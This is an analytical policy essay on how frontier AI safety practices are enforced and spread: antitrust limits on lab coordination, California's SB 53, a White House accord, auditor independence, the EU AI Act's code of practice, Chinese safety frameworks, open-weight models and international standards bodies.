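Companies can use an industry body's power to punish against their competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which competed with theirs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian lab, raised a similar suspicion about AI standards in September, accusing the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

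On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, previously xAI) in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case concerns events six days earlier, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three labs publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the US.

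According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to labs agreeing to slow down, not to a lab slowing down by itself. Yet the case for an agreement is strongest where a lab would lose by acting alone, as with a long pause. A shared biology test carries less legal risk because it doesn't directly limit what labs sell, but labs also have less need of an agreement to run one. The risk would grow if the labs agreed to withhold something valuable, such as certification or cloud services, from a company that refused the test, because a stronger punishment looks more like a boycott.

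Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The government has not welcomed such requests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

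Lawyers tend to favour options short of an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned against letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that defence. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave labs more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

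A business review letter would probably be enough for common tests and incident reports. It would not stop customers from suing, and it would be a weak basis for an agreement to slow down.

### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the antitrust problem because the state, not a group of competitors, imposes the duty. Its main provisions cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new frontier model they must release a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office a summary of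 their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting public bodies check their claims. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This matters because employees can see whether a lab ran a test, which the state usually can't.

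Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A lab that skipped a $1.1 million test with an even chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of at most $500,000, so the fine alone might not deter it. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost it much more.

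A company can also legally abandon a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is fairly easy, though the publication rule makes it hard to do secretly. The law may discourage precise promises, since nobody can prove that a company broke a commitment to do what it considers "appropriate".

A lab's fine does not depend on whether its rivals comply, so adoption by more labs adds little to the penalty. Adoption by more states makes the duties somewhat harder to repeal. The Carnegie report says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a lab seeking repeal would have to persuade three legislatures, although Congress could override all three at once.

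### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, sets out more checks than California's law requires but has no legal force. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of checks: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

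The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

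Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, but a task force monitors it. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and Ferguson is one of the vice-chairs. In October it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force can't fine a company for breaking the accord, but the same government buys AI and enforces antitrust law, so companies might want to stay on good terms with it.

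This kind of pressure probably grows with adoption. If five companies have hired auditors, the task force can easily single out the sixth. But the pressure depends on the administration's interest, and a president could drop the arrangement without asking Congress or even announcing it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which would make them much harder to reverse.

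### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a different system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers decided which auditor went to which factory, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Later in the experiment, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

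Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also involved a regulator who could act on the results. Still, it suggests that who pays and chooses the auditor may matter more than whether there is one. The accord's published terms leave that choice to each company.

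Labs have begun to let some outsiders see much more than an ordinary auditor would. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

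The assessors have access comparable to that of bank examiners, but less power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish criticism, and a lab could end the arrangement under the terms of its agreements. Doing so would be embarrassing, particularly while a rival kept its assessors, so the practice may become somewhat harder to abandon as more labs adopt it. It might also become harder to expand, because METR already works inside both companies and few people have the skills to join it.

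Britain relies on the AI Security Institute for similar expertise. The institute, which set out a best-practice plan in October 2026, is part of a government department, so labs neither choose nor pay it. But the government gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Labs can decline its advice, and ministers could change its priorities without passing a law. Its influence comes from its skill at testing and from the possibility that a regulator, insurer or court will later treat its advice as describing reasonable care.

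### Mandated or locked in?

An enforced practice might not meet the test for lock-in set out at the start. If a lab tests its models only because California or an insurer requires it to, it will stop when the requirement ends.

Some practices decline once they are no longer enforced. In 2000 Florida stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Nearly all riders had worn one under the old law, and within about two years only about half did. Many of those who stopped must already have paid for a helmet, but they still disliked wearing it.

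Other rules gain support from the companies that have paid to comply with them. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury emissions from power stations. By 2018 electricity companies reported having spent more than $18 billion to comply. When the agency reconsidered the legal basis for the rule, the industry's main trade associations asked it to leave the limits in place. Their members had already installed the equipment, and some worried that without the rule they would struggle to recover the cost from customers. The agency withdrew its legal justification in 2020 but kept the limits.

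In the five-lab example, a penalty of 3 kept labs following a practice that cost 10 and was worth 7. Suppose that after some years of compliance a lab has built the software and trained the staff, so continuing costs only 8. A penalty of 1 is now enough. If the cost falls below 7, the lab will continue even after a repeal. Past investment then sustains a practice the lab adopted under compulsion, which counts as lock-in if a lab starting from scratch would not choose it.

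Even if the cost stays above 7, the rule may last because companies come to favour it. The rule gives established labs an advantage, since a new competitor would have to build from nothing what they already have. This is the "moat" that the Trump administration suspects. It could make a rule durable for bad reasons as well as good ones. For example, labs might defend an expensive, outdated test because a start-up could not afford it.

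Auditors and specialists also have an interest in the rule, because it creates their jobs. The people who know how to run such a system are already moving between the organisations involved. The Carnegie report credits writers and advisers who include one now working at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. This movement spreads expertise and makes a rule easier to run, though it may also make regulators more sympathetic to the labs.

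How far the reply succeeds depends on how burdensome a practice is to keep up. Reporting systems, security controls and yearly audits resemble the power stations' equipment, because much of the expense comes at the beginning. Holding back a finished model is more like wearing the helmet, because the burden is as great the tenth time as the first. No auditor's job depends on it, and a lab would have good reason to stop as soon as the rule ended.

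## Whether safety practices cross borders

A strict rule can affect companies far beyond the place that adopted it. If a lab has to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data before it can sell a model in Europe, it will probably sell the same model in Brazil, even if no Brazilian law requires the removal, because training a second one would be very expensive.

### The Brussels effect

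*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) calls this the Brussels effect and gives five conditions for it. The place that sets the rule needs a large market, regulators with the skill and powers to enforce the rule, and the political will to be strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily leave. European shoppers will stay in Europe whatever the rules on toy safety, but investors can move their money to avoid a tax. Finally, companies must find it hard to vary their products or conduct between markets. Otherwise, they will obey the rule only in Europe.

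Companies can find it difficult to treat markets separately for economic, legal or technical reasons. Dow Chemical made all its production meet European chemical rules because separate production for Europe would have cost too much. When the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between General Electric and Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge anywhere, even though both were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal. Google changed its data storage worldwide because it struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe. Bradford notes that technical obstacles like Google's may disappear as companies develop ways round them.

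The effect fails where companies can cheaply do things differently in different regions. Carmakers fit different emission controls for different countries, film distributors used to sell DVDs that played only in one region, and a multinational can give its European staff longer holidays than its American staff. The effect also depends on how much a company sells in the regulated market. A European rule on recyclable car parts hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean exporters adjusted to it.

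Bradford calls this voluntary extension of a rule the de facto Brussels effect. Companies that have paid to comply may then ask their own governments to impose the same rule on competitors that don't export. If they succeed, the rule becomes law in their countries too, which Bradford calls the de jure Brussels effect.

### What can a lab confine to one market?

A lab will extend a European rule to the rest of the world if a separate version of its model would cost more than it saved. Suppose filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would cost a lab $20 million in lost sales outside Europe, while training a second, unfiltered model would cost $300 million. The lab will filter the data for everyone. Now suppose refusing certain biology questions would also cost $20 million in lost sales outside Europe, but the lab could switch off the refusals there for $1 million. It will refuse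 only in Europe.

| Practice | What a lab can confine to Europe |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Very little, without training a second model |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation before release | The delay, but not the results |
| Refusing certain requests | Nearly everything, by checking where a customer is |
| Public report | Nothing, once it is public |

Filtering is slightly easier to vary by region than the table suggests, since a lab could train one filtered model and later teach the missing material to a copy for use outside Europe. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried something similar. Their filtered models still did badly on dangerous biology after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models were small, and a large lab could do much more retraining.

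Evaluations cross borders only in part. Once a lab has paid to test a model for Europe, the results apply to the same model everywhere, so the lab saves nothing by ignoring them elsewhere. But it can launch elsewhere before the tests are finished. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but not to EU users until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. A lab could likewise launch a model in America in June, finish the tests required for Europe in July and launch in Europe in August. The results would apply to the model Americans were already using, but they would come too late to affect the decision to release it there.

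People in other countries can read a lab's safety report if it is public, but the lab can send a confidential report to the regulator instead unless the rule requires publication. A lab could also limit the report to the version of its model that it sells in Europe, though this makes little difference if it sells the same version everywhere.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those with the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all these companies, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models. Signatories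 to that chapter promise, among other things, to base release decisions on whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories of the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

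The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A lab with revenue of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, whereas California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models.

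Europe meets most of Bradford's conditions, though some less clearly than others. Its market is large enough, since EU countries are among OpenAI's top markets for subscribers, according to the company's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. Its enforcement capacity is more doubtful. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

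Political will may be weakening too. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later. The original proposal made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards. The delay doesn't directly affect frontier models, because the Act lets their developers rely on the code until a European standard for these models exists.

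Bradford thought foreign governments could do little about the Brussels effect, but the US is now testing that view. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Such pressure could make the Commission reluctant to enforce its rules even if it keeps them.

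### Have signatories changed what they do elsewhere?

The clearest sign of a Brussels effect is in the labs' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code, and it doesn't limit its procedures to European users. It covers the four risks the EU code specifies: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence an election. Anthropic's compliance framework, published in December 2025, covers the same four, although the company's voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. California's law doesn't count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the labs probably added it because of the code.

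Conduct may change less. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not yet worked out detailed risk levels for it. It also thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand, and monitoring is easier to confine to one region.

Other parts of the code ask for what leading labs were already doing. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) points out that the company had tested models and published system cards for years. When Anthropic decided to sign, it said it had long championed the code's principles. Labs' frameworks helped shape the code, and METR (2025) then based a template for new frameworks primarily on the code's safety chapter. A company in Canada or South Korea that used the template would be following European rules even if it sold nothing in Europe.

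Requirements about how a company is organised could have more effect outside Europe. The code requires companies to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advises companies on how to assign these responsibilities, drawing on other safety-critical industries. Since a lab has only one board and one chief executive, it would struggle to confine these changes to Europe. But assigning someone responsibility for risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will delay the release of a dangerous model.

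Nobody seems to have compared signatories' testing outside Europe before and after the code in a way that isolates the code's effect. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the Act would influence companies and laws abroad, while Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast a more limited effect. Both were written before the EU drafted its code for general-purpose models, so neither settles the question.

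Anthropic's arrangement also suggests how a company might reverse the effect. It keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, which it says reflects its own view of best practice. If Europe dropped a duty, Anthropic could delete it from the framework without changing the policy. The separation lets outsiders see roughly which practices the company says it would follow without the law.

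### China's commitments and frameworks

Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of Western companies, but have published much less about how they carry them out. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the three had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the industry ministry, organised the effort. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and study the risks of advanced AI. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, published seven months earlier, but the Chinese companies didn't commit to defining an intolerable level of risk at which they would stop.

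The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a model must not cross. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

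The laboratory also tested Chinese and Western models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. It found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

The Shanghai framework probably resembles Western ones in large part because they have common origins. They borrow from the same international standards on risk management, which explains why they go through similar stages. Scientists from China and the West also met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines that included self-replication, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception, all of which appear in the Shanghai framework. The framework is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers reached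 the same conclusions independently. It also isn't the policy of DeepSeek or Alibaba, and neither company has to follow it.

China's official rules for chatbots look much more like an independent design. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination or personal rights. A company should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Its model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but it guides the safety assessments that companies need before launching a public chatbot. These rules grew out of China's controls on online content, and no Western government has an equivalent. They are also more precise than most Western frameworks, which rarely specify a passing score.

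China's government has begun to consider the dangers that Western labs emphasise. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance and sets no tests that a frontier model must pass.

The leading companies' publications mostly reflect the rules on content. DeepSeek had no safety framework, but it published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. The tests covered discrimination, harmful requests and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and compared R1 with Western models, but did not include an uplift trial for dangerous biology. DeepSeek may run more tests in private, but rivals can't copy them without knowing about them.

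### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those copies, block dangerous requests or withdraw a model after finding a fault. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and reported much better results with a separate system that screens conversations. People who download R1 don't have to use that system.

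They can also remove the safeguards inside the model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Many people would welcome Perplexity's change, but the same freedom lets others remove a model's refusal to help with a pathogen.

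When a developer releases a model this way, users can easily undo its refusals. Filtering is harder to undo because someone has to teach the model what is missing, although EleutherAI's filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it. A public report remains useful. Evaluation becomes more important because the developer can't reverse the release, but it has to account for how others might modify the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It released the models after concluding that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold.

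Open release can strengthen the Brussels effect before a launch and weaken it afterwards. A developer usually publishes the same file for everyone, so anything the EU requires in that file reaches users everywhere. Meta tried to divide the market in 2024 by excluding people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models. The licence gave Meta legal rights against Europeans who used the models but did little to stop them from getting copies.

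Downloadable models also make some safeguards less worthwhile for closed labs. In the earlier example of five labs, each lab valued its own reduction in risk at 3, and a penalty of 3 was just enough to keep the practice in use. Suppose the practice is a filter against misuse, and half of the criminals it stops would switch to an equally capable downloadable model. The reduction in risk is then worth 1.5, so the penalty has to rise to 4.5.

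This argument is weaker if the best open-weight models are less capable than the closed ones, because criminals who switch get a worse model. It also doesn't apply to every practice. A lab that checks whether its own model might deceive its staff gets the same benefit regardless of which models other people can download.

### International standards

A formal international standard could reach countries that the Brussels effect misses. The main route is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024), the committee had issued 17 AI standards and reports and had 27 more in progress. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and the standards are voluntary.

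International standard-setting is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). A standard published in 2023, when Anthropic released its first safety framework, would normally be due for revision in 2028, but Anthropic was already on version 3.4 of its framework by July 2026. The committee also waits for its members to propose new work, and at the time of Fort's paper it had done little specific to frontier models.

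Slow revision is less of a problem for some standards than for others. A definition of "incident" could last for years, while a biology test might be obsolete within months. It would be sensible to standardise how labs report a test, who checks it and what evidence they keep, and let a body that can act faster choose the test questions.

Rivalry between governments makes agreement harder, but hasn't prevented it. Kerry describes an American system led by industry, a Chinese one directed by the state, and a European one in which the Commission can request standards to support its laws. All three still take part in international work. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as a national standard in 2024. The standard lets organisations choose which risks to address and which tests to run, so governments that disagree about which risks matter can still accept it. Governments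 would find it much harder to agree on a standard for when to stop training a model.

Fort considers three groups that could write safety standards. Like-minded countries could move quickly and might agree on thresholds for dangerous models, but other countries would have less reason to accept their standards. A group that included both the US and China could start with plans for responding to incidents, which would benefit both countries even if they distrusted each other. A fully global group would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and have less expertise.

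### The network of government institutes

Government AI institutes can work faster than ISO because they have their own technical staff and don't need a formal vote to try a new test. Britain and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed three months later. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco. Its members have jointly tested models to see how differences in method affect the results. If institutes in Singapore and London can get the same result from the same test, a lab has less reason to repeat it for each government.

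The network can't make labs take part. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it enforces the AI Act. A method the network developed could therefore become compulsory in Europe, and it could affect what labs did elsewhere if the results were hard to confine to Europe.

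China was not a founding member of the international network. Araujo and colleagues described an earlier body, the Chinese AI Safety Network, as having few government links. In February 2025, a group of leading Chinese research institutions launched a better-connected body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly to represent China in international discussions. The international network's methods could still reach China through published papers, but Chinese labs wouldn't have helped design them and might see little reason to trust them.

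The American position has also changed. By the end of 2025, the US and British institutes and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the network's new name emphasised measurement. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said she would keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government can oppose such a body and still benefit from comparing test methods, so the network's technical work may survive the disagreement about rules.
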